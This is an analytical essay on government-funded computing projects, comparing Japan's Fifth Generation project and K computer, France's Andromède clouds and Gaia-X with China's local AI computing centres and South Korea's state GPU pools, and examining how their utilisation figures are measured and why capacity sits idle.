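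ICOT found it hard to combine logic programming with parallel computing. It began with Prolog, a European logic language that tries one rule and, if that leads nowhere, goes back and tries another. Furukawa describes Prolog's lack of concurrency as a serious problem. ICOT therefore designed a new language, KL1, in which each rule has a "guard", a condition that the computer checks first. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that languages of this type run the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discard the alternatives. This makes parallel work easier but gives up the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive.

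ICOT and the manufacturers built five models of "parallel inference machine", including one with 512 processors and one with 256. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, report a speed of about 150 million inferences per second, near the lower end of the target. The software included a legal reasoning system, tools for comparing protein sequences, and a theorem prover that settled some open problems in algebra. But these applications never got beyond demonstrations, and Feigenbaum and Shrobe say the manufacturers became disenchanted because the project lacked useful applications and used a programming language outside the mainstream. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported when the project ended that most of the manufacturers had built one-off prototypes and put nothing into production.

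### How ordinary processors overtook it

ICOT's own figures show that its special hardware had lost its speed advantage over commercial workstations. *What is PIM?*, ICOT's description of the machines, gives 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for each processor on a simple list-joining test. Uchida reports that KL1 programs, once translated into the common language C, ran at 2 million inferences per second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment Corporation. The commercial processors were therefore roughly three to twelve times as fast as ICOT's purpose-built ones. The comparison is loose because Uchida does not name the test behind the workstation figures, but the workstations would still be faster if those figures were twice too high.

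Furukawa says that the speed of the project's individual processors quadrupled every three years, or nearly 60% a year. But general-purpose chips had a much larger market to pay for each new design. *Report on ICOT*, by an outside evaluator, says that a processor built for one programming language can beat a general-purpose one, but that less money goes into developing it. Its speed advantage therefore lasts only until the next few generations of general-purpose chips.

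Nearly all of the software depended on the hardware that had lost out. When ICOT released 77 programs to the public in 1992, many of the largest could run only on its own machines. A smaller staff spent most of the follow-on project fixing this, using simplified versions of the programs. By late 1994, users at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files, though downloads are weak evidence of use.

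A government that buys Nvidia GPUs avoids much of this risk, because the private market is improving those chips and users can take their programs elsewhere. The risk returns if the government insists on domestic AI chips with their own software. Japan's current programme, which subsidises private GPU clouds, is closer to the first approach.

### Did it train a generation?

A committee convened by MITI rated the results highly as academic work but judged that companies could not commercialise them within a few years. Defenders say commercialisation is the wrong test. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that the project was basic research with no plans for commercial products, and that Americans exaggerated the threat it posed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, also say that industrial competitiveness was never the goal.

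Furukawa's account partly supports them. He says the planners wanted to move from catching up with foreign technology to making their own scientific contribution. But he wrote this in 1993, once it was clear that no products were coming. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* says MITI started the project to boost Japan's computer industry. The ministry probably wanted both, and pure research alone would hardly explain why 500 people at manufacturers and software houses worked on it.

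The other defence of the project is that it trained people. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits it with nurturing a generation of researchers in fields where Japan had been weak. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, expected large benefits as visiting researchers returned to their companies. Estimates of how many people the project trained vary widely. Ishikawa mentions about 100 young engineers, while a June 1992 New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* gives "hundreds, perhaps thousands". Uchida counts about 30 researchers who moved to major universities between fiscal 1991 and 1993, and says many of them earned doctorates for their work on the project.

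Uchida's number is the most solid, and it is a real gain for Japanese computer science. The larger claims don't account for what the engineers would have done without the project. Most already had jobs at large electronics firms and would have learned something else there, perhaps how to build the workstations that outcompeted the project's machines. Several of the favourable witnesses worked on the project or in logic programming. The training was probably valuable, but nobody has shown that it was worth 54 billion yen.

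Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* credits the project with prompting the European research programme ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey programme, which brought companies and universities together. Garvey puts ESPRIT at $1.5 billion over five years, Alvey at $500 million and the American Strategic Computing Initiative at about $1 billion. Japan's rivals together committed around seven times what Japan spent, partly out of fear of Japanese machines that never reached the market.

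Universities took several of the Fifth Generation project's machines for teaching and research. The National Science Museum in Tokyo preserves two of the models, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

### France's Andromède plan

France's Andromède plan carried far less technical risk. Around 2010, the French government decided that the country needed a cloud provider outside the reach of American law. It first tried to form one consortium with the telecoms company Orange, the defence group Thales and the software company Dassault Systèmes. Dassault left after a dispute, and the state instead backed two competing companies, which both opened in 2012. Orange and Thales owned most of Cloudwatt, while the telecoms company SFR and the computer maker Bull owned most of Numergy. The state took a third of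 each company through the public investor Caisse des Dépôts, committing €75 million of each one's planned €225 million in capital.

Cloudwatt and Numergy both sold ordinary cloud services, mainly rented servers and storage, and their managers spoke of reaching annual revenues in the hundreds of millions of euros within a few years. French press reports put their combined 2014 revenue at less than €10 million. The state never required public bodies, the obvious customers, to buy from them. Amazon kept cutting prices and adding services, and the two companies were also splitting a small market.

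The state sold its shares within about four years. Orange bought the rest of Cloudwatt in 2015, and SFR took over Numergy soon afterwards. Orange closed Cloudwatt at the start of 2020 and moved customers to another of its services, which ran on technology from the Chinese company Huawei. The public loss was at most €150 million, since the state recovered some money from selling its shares.

France did get domestic cloud companies, but mostly outside the plan. OVH, a private hosting firm the state had left out, had revenue of more than €600 million in the year Cloudwatt closed. Dassault later backed Outscale, which also survived. Their survival suggests that a French cloud was possible despite the plan's failure, and it reflects poorly on the officials' choice of firms.

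France has since relied more on rules than on shareholdings. Whyman describes a French security certificate for clouds that handle sensitive data, which requires a provider to be at least 61% European-owned. Google and Microsoft responded by licensing their technology to French ventures. Cloudwatt's two founders now sell this American technology under French control, Thales as Google's partner and Orange as one of Microsoft's. The scale of the competition helps explain why, since Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on its European Sovereign Cloud, about 17 times the planned capital of Cloudwatt and Numergy combined.

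### Gaia-X and the German clouds

Whyman's essay gives two examples of stranded sovereign infrastructure, Gaia-X and an early version of "Cloud Deutschland". The second is probably Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, which opened in 2016. Microsoft supplied the software, and a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to the data, so that American authorities could not compel Microsoft to hand it over. The service cost more than Microsoft's normal cloud and received new features later. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021.

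That service fits the definition of a stranded asset, but it was a commercial product and the companies bore the loss. The federal government's own system, the Bundescloud, was still in service in 2025. The government's IT centre, ITZBund, runs it for ministries and federal agencies. Because these users are captive, the Bundescloud does not have to compete with Amazon for customers, so its survival alone is weak evidence of its cost or quality.

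Gaia-X began in 2019 as a German proposal, and France soon joined. It was designed to write common rules so that customers could combine services from many providers, see where their data was and move it. Politicians often described it more ambitiously, as Europe's answer to the American cloud companies. Twenty-two French and German organisations founded the association that runs it, which later admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei as members. The French cloud company Scaleway, one of the founders, left in 2021 in protest at their influence.

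By 2025, Gaia-X had produced technical specifications, a labelling scheme and software that checks whether a service follows the rules. Industry groups had built on its ideas, most visibly in Catena-X, which carmakers and their suppliers use to exchange data about parts. Gaia-X had not produced a European rival to Amazon. It never owned data centres that could stand empty, so "stranded" is the wrong word for it. It failed more like an AI campus that a government announces and nobody builds, except that it produced some useful standards. Andromède would be better evidence for Whyman's claim than either of these examples.

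### A supercomputer that stayed busy

The K computer had a far larger budget than Andromède and did not need to win commercial customers. RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, developed it with Fujitsu in Kobe for about 110 billion yen of public money. In 2011 it became the first machine to exceed 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, on the standard supercomputer benchmark. It opened to users in September 2012 and ran until August 2019.

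Japan's K computer project nearly ended before the machine was finished. RIKEN had planned to combine two kinds of processor, but NEC and Hitachi, which were responsible for one of them, withdrew in 2009 as the recession cut their profits. RIKEN changed the design and continued with Fujitsu's processors alone. Later that year, a newly elected government reviewed its predecessor's spending, and its panel recommended all but freezing the project. Scientists, including several Nobel laureates, protested, which showed that the machine already had prospective users, and the government restored most of the money.

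The operators of Japan's K computer reported in 2014 that it was available 94% of the time and that about 80% of its 82,944 nodes, each a processor with its own memory, were busy. The share of busy nodes is the equivalent of GPU load. If the 80% held throughout the machine's life, construction cost about 28 yen for each hour that a node was in use. At 30%, it would have cost 73 yen. Neither figure includes electricity or staff.

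By the end of its life, K was obsolete but still busy. In 2019, the American supercomputer Summit was about fourteen times as fast on the same benchmark and used less power. Researchers kept using K because access was free or cheap and because private clouds did not offer thousands of closely connected processors for a single simulation of an earthquake or a protein. It is therefore hard to argue that they would have rented equivalent computing elsewhere.

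RIKEN then dismantled K and installed its successor, Fugaku, in the same building. Users could move much of their software to Fugaku because both machines ran Linux and supported the standard scientific programming languages. The operating staff, power supply and research groups also stayed in place.

### What separated K from the others

| Project | Public money | Users before it opened | Could users' software run elsewhere? | Private competition | What remained |
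|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 54 billion yen | Mostly its own researchers | Mostly not, until 1993 | Ordinary workstations | Trained researchers, free software, machines in universities and a museum |
| Andromède | €150 million committed | Hoped-for public bodies | Yes | Amazon, OVH | Little at either company |
| Gaia-X | Mainly research grants | Member companies | Yes | American clouds | Specifications and data-sharing schemes |
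| K computer | About 110 billion yen | University and institute researchers | Largely | Little at that scale | Its successor, staff and users |

The clearest difference between these projects is whether they started with an established group of users. Japanese universities had run shared supercomputer centres for decades, so many people already had programs that needed a larger machine. ICOT had to create the programs, the language and the users at the same time. Cloudwatt and Numergy had to win customers from companies that were already serving them well.

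Private competition is a better guide to how these projects turned out than technical ambition. Unlike K, the three projects that disappointed all competed with products that thousands of paying customers were already funding. Technical bets had a less consistent effect. The Fifth Generation project's bet hurt it badly because ICOT could change the programming language but not the decision to build special hardware around logic. Cloudwatt failed without making a comparable bet. RIKEN dropped half of K's original design but kept its users, who cared mainly about speed and a familiar programming environment.

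National AI clusters fall between these cases. They resemble K when they give large blocks of time to researchers who cannot afford to rent it, and Cloudwatt when they sell small amounts of computing to firms that can buy it from Amazon instead. On this evidence, a government should identify users who are waiting for computing time before it orders chips.

Robinson and Torvik's prediction that new governments drop their predecessors' projects fits these cases poorly. Japan's new government tried to drop the K computer but backed down. The new French government that took office in May 2012 went ahead with Andromède, whose failure later showed in its sales figures.

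But four cases cannot establish a rate of success, and these four were not chosen at random. The Fifth Generation project and Andromède are well known largely because they disappointed people, and K is included because it was full. With so few cases, almost any plausible trait will seem to separate success from failure. Testing Whyman's "often" would require a complete list of state computing projects from some period, including little-known university machines. The projects on such a list would probably look better than the famous failures, because publicly funded scientific computers are common and many have long queues. The test would also require a fixed standard of success, since the Fifth Generation project counts as a failure by its products and perhaps as a modest success by its people.

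## China's local computing centres

By June 2026, China had more than 500 "intelligent computing centres" (data centres equipped mainly with AI chips) in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu. Telecom operators and cloud companies own many of them, but cities and counties have backed a large number through companies they control. Chinese commentators often cite these local centres as proof that officials build computing capacity that nobody uses.

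Counts of the centres are rough. 心智观察所 (2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生*, a column on the news site Guancha, put the total, including planned centres, at just over 500 in July. Capacity figures are firmer, though official sources still differ by about a tenth. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) gives the industry ministry's total of 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, while Internet Info Agency (2026) reports 2,400 EFLOPS for the same date from the head of a state data institute. One EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, about what a thousand H100s do at the 16-bit precision common in Chinese statistics. On paper, the ministry's total equals about 2.2 million H100s, nearly three times as many as a year earlier.

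### How a county comes to own a cluster

Some of the places building centres are very small. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned one for 1.5 billion yuan (about $220 million). Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, wants to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island (Chen, 2026, *Backlash vs boom*). Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre.

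A city can register a centre as digital infrastructure, which lets it use the usual channels for financing public works. According to 心智观察所, a state-owned company then puts the centre on its balance sheet, draws on policy funds and bank credit, and promotes the centre to attract other investors. Much of the cost falls on local government financing vehicles, which are companies that cities set up to borrow for public works and are already heavily in debt.

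Some subsidies encourage buying hardware. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026), another Huxiu essay, reports that Hunan province pays 10% of the cost of equipment and software, up to 20 million yuan, for projects above 50 petaflops. A cluster of roughly 50 H100s reaches that threshold, so quite small projects qualify. The payment grows with what the owner spends, whether or not anyone uses the machines. Other places subsidise users instead. In 2025 Hubei issued 50 million yuan of vouchers covering 10% of customers' spending on computing.

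赛格大道 argues that officials build before they have customers because of how their superiors judge them. Beijing wants self-sufficiency in computing, which is hard to measure, so local officials report what they can count: money invested, racks installed, rated petaflops and progress against the plan. Companies care about card-hours (one chip running for one hour) and the cost of processing a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A finished centre can therefore count as a success for the official who approved it even if it has no customers. The state newspaper Economic Daily, in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), adds that many owners had no clear customers in mind when their projects were approved and learned only later that local firms needed far less computing than they had built.

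This explanation rests on circumstantial evidence, but it accounts for why building continued after the low use rates became public. It also fits officials outside Robinson and Torvik's model, since a county chief can win his superiors' approval as soon as a centre opens.

A more charitable explanation is that officials built early because demand was rising fast. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) implies an average of 58 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and by March 2026 daily usage had passed 140 trillion. Building ahead of such growth is sensible if the new centres can serve that demand, so the dispute is more about the quality and location of the computing than the total amount.

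### What the conflicting figures measure

Estimates of how much of this computing is in use run from 20% to 71%. Most of the gap comes from the measures.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | Industry ministry, June 2026 | Racks filled | All computing facilities, with or without AI chips |
| 36.8% | CAICT, for 2025 | Card-hours used, against card-hours available | AI chips, at an unstated set of centres |
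| About 30% | Inspur's AI research institute | "Average use", method unstated | AI centres |
| Below 30% | Tencent Cloud, 2026 | Useful output, against rated output | AI centres |
| "80% idle" | An estimate that JPMorgan passed on | Share of data centres that may be idle | All data centres |

The ministry's number is a rack utilisation rate, so it doesn't measure how busy the servers are. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) shortened it to an "overall utilization rate", which makes it look as if the servers were in use 71% of the time.

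The 36.8% comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. It estimated that about 3.8 billion card-hours were available in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion. Both Huxiu essays credit CAICT without naming a publication. Economic Daily presents the figure as the national rate. 郭 (2026), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, does the same in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary in the financial daily Yicai.

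The 36.8% can't be a national rate. The estimate's 3.8 billion or so card-hours are what 434,000 chips provide in a year. Industry data in CAICT's own *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) show that Chinese buyers bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024 alone, so the estimate must leave out most of the country's chips. It probably covers centres that rent computing to others and omits the clusters that Alibaba or ByteDance run for themselves. If so, 36.8% is the rate for the weaker part of the industry, and the national rate is higher.

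The claim that 80% of China's data centres are idle spread from a JPMorgan report, *Beyond the Benchmarks*, which said only that the share was as high as 80% according to some data. 心智观察所 objects that the figure lumps together ordinary web hosting, cloud computing, supercomputers and AI centres. The figure may also be a garbled version of a Reuters source's estimate that utilisation at some centres was 20% to 30%, since 20% utilisation is easily misreported as 80% of centres being idle.

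Tencent Cloud's figure is the most informative because the company says how it got there. Zhang Jin, who runs its solutions business, gave this formula at an industry conference in Shanghai:

productive computing = rated computing × efficiency × load

Efficiency is how fast chips run when they have work, as a share of their rated speed, and load is the share of chips in use. Zhang put the national averages at 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.3. In a centre with 1,000 chips, 500 are typically busy, doing the rated work of 300. By Zhang's numbers, 50 of every 100 yuan spent on computing go to idle chips and another 20 are lost because the busy chips run below their rated speed. Many articles wrongly conclude that all 70 yuan buy idle machines.

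More customers would raise a centre's load, but raising its efficiency takes engineering work. Zhang blamed the efficiency losses on networks that drop data (a loss of 0.1% can reduce a cluster's output by about half), memory that breaks into fragments too small for the next job, and pauses between the two stages of inference.

A score of 0.3 is also less bad than it looks. CAICT's report counts 40% to 50% of rated speed as good for a training cluster, so even a completely full and well-run one would score about 0.45. Tencent's "efficiency" must be a looser measure than CAICT's, since its 0.6 for the average centre would otherwise beat CAICT's figure for a good one. Tencent Cloud sells software meant to fix these losses, and Inspur sells servers, so neither is a neutral source. The 36.8% and the 30% don't corroborate each other, though 科技四少 claims they do, because the 36.8% measures only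 load. Multiplied by Tencent's 0.6, it would give about 22%.

### Where the idle machines are

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no cards in the company's cloud servers were idle. Economic Daily reports that some leading model developers stopped taking new subscribers because they were running out of computing power. Paratera, a listed company that rents out computing power, says it runs at 90% to 95% of capacity and has orders into 2028.

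Meanwhile, a centre in a western city, planned for about 1,000 cards, had filled fewer than half of its racks and used less than 30% of its installed servers. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Those figures imply running costs of at least 23 yuan ($3.35) per card-hour used, excluding the cost of the chips. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for an average of $2.74 an hour.

郭 breaks the rates down by size:

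| Centre | Use | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cards or more | Over 70% of racks filled in most, but 25% to 40% server use | Six to eight years to recover the investment |
| About 1,000 cards, leading projects | 60% to 85% | Very profitable |
| About 1,000 cards, most state-owned or western ones | 25% to 45% | Long-running losses |
| Under 500 cards | No rate given | Price war; most lose money, except a few with government or other reliable customers |

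The low rate for the largest clusters is odd, since several owners say their clusters are full. 郭 doesn't define "server use". If it means useful arithmetic, the upper end of the range is close to what CAICT calls good. If it means load, many of these clusters are badly underused. Either way, their payback period is worrying because it is longer than a GPU's likely useful life.

The pattern is similar across types of owner. The three state telecom operators have 28% of the market and are profitable overall. Cloud companies have 25% and are turning profitable, while specialist computing firms have 22% and range from very profitable to failing. That leaves about a quarter for platforms owned by local governments. 郭 names these platforms, along with small and old-fashioned centres, as the main holders of idle capacity. CAICT also singles out centres led by local governments as needing to deliver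 more.

### Why customers can't use them

Weak software for lesser-known chips is probably the most important cause. 郭 writes that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run at full load and have sold their new capacity in advance. Some of their high-end cards would still fetch 70% of the original price after five years. Centres with other Chinese brands are mostly idle. Nvidia's CUDA software has tools built up over years and engineers trained to use it, and customers who leave it have to rewrite and retest their programs with little help. Huawei has closed enough of that gap to fill its machines, which suggests that the obstacle is immature software, not the chip's Chinese origin.

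A shortage of skilled operators has a similar effect. Economic Daily describes an unnamed project whose staff did not know the chip's low-level software and could not raise utilisation. After the manufacturer's engineers moved in, utilisation rose above 80%, even though the hardware and location stayed the same. 郭 complains that many local governments run centres like property developments, putting up the building and waiting for tenants.

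Distance from users can leave western centres emptier than eastern ones, but it can't explain low average use nationally unless much of the eastern capacity is unsuitable too. The west has 32.6% of capacity and an estimated 11% of demand, while the east has 55.9% of capacity and 74% of demand. If customers used only 36.8% of the national total, the east would need 27% of that total, about half of the capacity it already has.

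Network delay rules out only some kinds of work for remote centres. Signals from some regions take up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for live chat and 200 for generating images, and training can happen anywhere. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power, has attracted DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. It is fairly close to Beijing, but its main advantage over counties with empty centres is probably having large customers that bring their own work.

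The shift from training to inference hurt centres whose planners in 2023 and 2024 expected every industry to train its own large model. Most firms instead wanted to run or adapt an existing one. CAICT says that training a leading model takes a cluster of 10,000 cards, while about 100 petaflops is enough for inference or adapting smaller models. The shift should therefore have helped small centres, and it did help a few. Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei, has a centre of only 150 petaflops that offers DeepSeek's open-weight models, and both CAICT and Xinhua put its use above 80%. Use of Ningbo's centre has also been above 80% since it opened in January 2023, and more than 40 organisations use it. CAICT and Xinhua chose these centres as success stories, so the examples show that local centres can find customers, but not how often they do.

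郭 presents brand, size, owner and region separately, so his figures can't show how much each matters on its own. A state-owned centre in western China with an obscure chip and no engineers counts as evidence for all four explanations.

His estimate of the national shortage is wrong because it treats a forecast of supply as demand. He compares June's 2,185 EFLOPS with a "demand" of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026 and finds a gap of about 17%. But 赵 (2026), in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*, reports the 2,576.5 figure as the capacity that the research firm IDC and Inspur expect China to have in 2026. The full order books and closed subscriptions are better evidence of a shortage, as is the limited supply of chips. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million.

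### Limits on building, and a national network

The central government's most direct remedy is to restrict new sites. In October 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told local governments that large new centres should in principle go only in the eight national hub regions, and urged them to consolidate small, inefficient ones. The hubs took more than 80% of new computing capacity in 2025, according to National Data Administration figures reported in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026), and held nearly 90% of AI capacity by June 2026.

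But hubs can be overbuilt too, and the rule does not stop Jiashan county from building because it lies inside the Yangtze delta hub. The industry ministry still encourages local governments to build "as needed", according to 中国电子报 (2026), and nearly 400 projects remain in the pipeline.

The other remedy is a national computing network that would send work to idle machines. A monitoring platform now covers about 70% of the country's AI computing, and the industry ministry says more than 70 new high-speed links have improved the network between hubs by 10%. Long-distance computing has worked in trials, including one in which China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart with at least 95% of the output of a single cluster.

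Monitoring systems can detect idle chips, but selling time on those chips is much harder. Economic Daily says that centres with different owners have no trusted way to meter the jobs they run for each other and settle payment. Combining different brands of chip also wastes much of their speed, and the idle centres are the ones with less common brands.

Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, has published turnover for a local version. Its platform pools 3,555 petaflops from 20 centres and had arranged 24 million yuan of business for 17 companies by late 2025. That is about $990 per petaflop, or roughly 24 days of rent for an H100 at the then-current price of $1.70 an hour. The centres also sell directly, so this turnover understates their total business, but it is not evidence that pooling had filled their capacity.

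No agency has published a 2026 figure comparable to CAICT's 36.8%, so it isn't known whether use has improved. Because capacity grew 177% in the year to June, customers would have had to do 2.8 times as much computing to keep the rate steady. Rentals rose 62% in the year to the first quarter, according to a Tencent executive in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), but they make up only about 5% of supply.

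Economic Daily makes more modest proposals of its own. It suggests that officials approve a centre only after customers have committed to using it, subsidise users instead of builders, and hand struggling centres to professional operators. These measures directly address the incentives and the skills. The only evidence so far that any of them works is the anonymous project that rose above 80%.

### An affordable loss?

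Idle centres seem to have done little to slow Chinese AI. According to 郭, they mostly didn't keep good chips from the companies that needed them, because the sought-after chips are in use and the idle ones are those that leading developers avoid. When those developers ran short of computing power, they rented it abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Chinese-backed projects make up about a third of the $49 billion invested in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. Chinese companies also kept releasing strong open-weight models.

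The harm could be larger if unpopular chips took scarce production capacity from chips in demand. Huawei gets about 43% of SMIC's limited advanced capacity, the chip designer Cambricon gets 11%, and more than a dozen other companies share the remaining 46%. Some of those companies, including Alibaba, make chips that are well used. But any wafer used for an unpopular chip in an empty county centre could have been used for a Huawei chip with a waiting customer. The number of such wafers is unknown.

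If local government platforms hold a quarter of China's AI capacity, they have about 550 EFLOPS. At Jiashan's cost of around 170,000 yuan per petaflop, that would have cost some 90 billion yuan. With 25% to 45% of it in use, roughly 50 to 70 billion yuan ($7 billion to $10 billion) of equipment would be idle. This estimate doubles if Jiashan's 5 billion yuan paid for only the first phase, and it is too low if the quarter is a share of revenue rather than capacity, since empty centres earn little. The idle equipment probably cost between a tenth and a fifth of the 680 billion yuan or more that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together planned to invest in 2026.

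China can afford that as a country, but the cost falls on city-owned borrowers that are already in debt. 心智观察所 expects the industry to follow solar panels and batteries, where overbuilding led to a shake-out that efficient producers survived. That comparison is too optimistic for the local centres, because a solar panel works for decades and runs without specialist software, while a chip installed in 2023 or 2024 will probably need replacing between 2027 and 2030.

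## South Korea's government GPUs and national models

By one count, only about half of the Nvidia chips that South Korea's government bought were working in September 2026. In China, by contrast, the least-used computing centres tend to hold chips that few engineers can program.

The government says the country will secure 260,000 advanced GPUs. 한 (2026), in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야*, reports that 81% of these are purchases companies have announced for themselves. The science ministry counts its own GPUs as secured once it has signed a contract or placed an order. The government's own target is about 50,000. Some 10,000 of those had arrived by November 2026, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026).

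### Two schemes, two sets of figures

The ministry lends GPUs to companies and researchers through two schemes. In the smaller one, it rents GPUs from private cloud companies and lends them mainly to industry. 남 and 한 (2026) published the utilisation figures in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*. The lawmaker Kim Woo-young had obtained them from the ministry and its National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA).

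| Utilisation of leased GPUs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 443 | 350 |
| 50% to 80% | 141 | 84 |
| 80% or more | 36 | 44 |
| Total | 620 | 478 |

In both years, more than 70% of the GPUs ran below half capacity. The utilization bands are so wide that the average could be anywhere from 16% to 60%. If every GPU were in the middle of its band, the average would be 38% in both years.

That is low compared with the 70% that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for a commercial data centre, but many companies may do worse. *기업 GPU 활용률 5% 불과”…엘리스·노타·래블업 등 해법 제시* (박, 2026) reports that the software vendor Cast AI analysed about 23,000 clusters on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds and found average GPU use of 5%. Cast AI sells tools for raising GPU use, so it has an incentive to publish a low figure.

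The larger scheme is a state-owned pool of 10,104 GPUs (7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s), which the government bought with a supplementary budget in 2025. The pool serves 215 projects. In September 2026, 51.8% of it was in use, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. This figure is less reliable than the leasing data because it comes from unnamed industry sources through the Korean news agency Newsis. It could be the share of chips that had a job at one moment or the average GPU load over the month.

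Even so, the pool may not have been a bad purchase. In April 2025 the government set aside 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) for 10,000 GPUs and the systems to run them, according to 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025). Spread over 10,104 chips and four years, that is about $2.90 an hour for each GPU. Adding $0.60 for power and staff, as in the earlier example, and dividing by the 51.8% utilisation rate gives about $6.70 for each hour of use. Renting the same mix of chips by the hour in early September would have cost $6.26 on average. The two are close only because rents had jumped during the shortage, and a tenant this large would have got a discount. At 80% utilisation, the pool's cost would fall to about $4.40.

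### Testing the ministry's reply

The ministry told 남 and 한 that it was still looking into why so many leased GPUs were underused. It said that the utilisation figure alone is a poor basis for judgement because utilisation varies so much with users' circumstances, but it did not explain how it calculates the figure. An official said that users held essentially all of the state-owned GPUs. The ministry distinguishes between a GPU that a researcher has temporarily stopped using and one that nobody has been given.

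The claim about allocation is probably true, and it is compatible with the 51.8% because chips can be allocated and still sit idle. But for applicants who were turned away, a chip that another user leaves idle is no more useful than one in a warehouse. DigitalToday reports that the first call for users drew 514 applications for 13,712 GPUs, and that the ministry approved 159 applications, for 4,224 GPUs.

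Fluctuation is a weaker defence. It can explain why one laboratory's chips are idle in a given week, but busy and quiet weeks should largely cancel out across many laboratories. If 200 projects of equal size each ran at full capacity half of the time, independently of one another, the pool's utilisation would stay between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. A reading of 51.8% would then be close to the long-run average. The argument is weaker if a few projects hold much of the pool, because one team pausing 1,000 GPUs between training runs would lower utilisation by ten percentage points. Fluctuation does not explain the leasing scheme's low utilisation, since the share of its GPUs below 50% was nearly the same two years running.

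The missing definition of utilization matters more. If the ministry averages over the whole period of an agreement, including the weeks when a team is still preparing its data, the figures understate chip use by established projects. If it measures GPU load, they overstate the useful work done.

### Why the chips might be idle

남 and 한 suggest pauses in research, allocations too large for the project, and the method of calculation as possible causes. They add that a lack of engineers deserves attention but that the published data don't prove it. None of these causes is established, but the rules of the state-owned pool make the first two likely.

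NIPA's guide for applicants, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), says that each project receives a fixed set of GPUs for the length of its agreement, so nobody else can use them while the project is paused. Many supercomputer centres instead use a shared queue, in which the next job starts as soon as machines are free. The smallest allocation is two servers, or 16 GPUs, even for a team that needs only four GPUs. Users may not run inference for a service on the GPUs, which could otherwise fill the gaps between training runs.

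Users have little financial reason to request fewer GPUs. Universities and research institutes pay nothing, and companies pay 5% to 10% of the market rate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. In the first call, applicants requested an average of 26.7 GPUs, and successful projects received an average of 26.6. Reviewers therefore seem to have rejected whole projects more often than they trimmed requests, though the successful teams may have requested more than the others.

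The evidence on engineers is broader but less direct. In a 2023 survey of 2,354 South Korean AI companies, 81.9% agreed they were short of staff. On a five-point scale of business difficulties, the companies rated a lack of AI staff at 4.25 and a lack of computing at 3.62. This suggests the government was addressing the smaller problem. But the survey predates the pool, and it left out universities, which received 62% of the GPUs in the first call. It also can't show whether the laboratories with idle chips lack engineers. A ministry could find out by comparing each project's utilisation with its number of engineers.

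South Korea's domestic AI chips are having similar trouble to the lesser-known Chinese brands. The ministry runs a separate scheme for Korean-designed neural processing units (NPUs), which are specialised AI chips, and tracks each one through five stages, from choosing a model to running a service. Of the 201 NPUs it allocated in 2025, only 26 had reached the last stage, while 89 were still at the stage where users convert a model to run on the chip.

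### Taking chips back

When it handed out the first batch of GPUs, the ministry promised to reclaim any that were underused. The April guide provided for a warning followed by removal but set no threshold for underuse. *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026) reports that NIPA set one on 26 November 2026. A user whose utilisation stays below 20% for two consecutive months must explain why, and NIPA can reassign the GPUs after a review.

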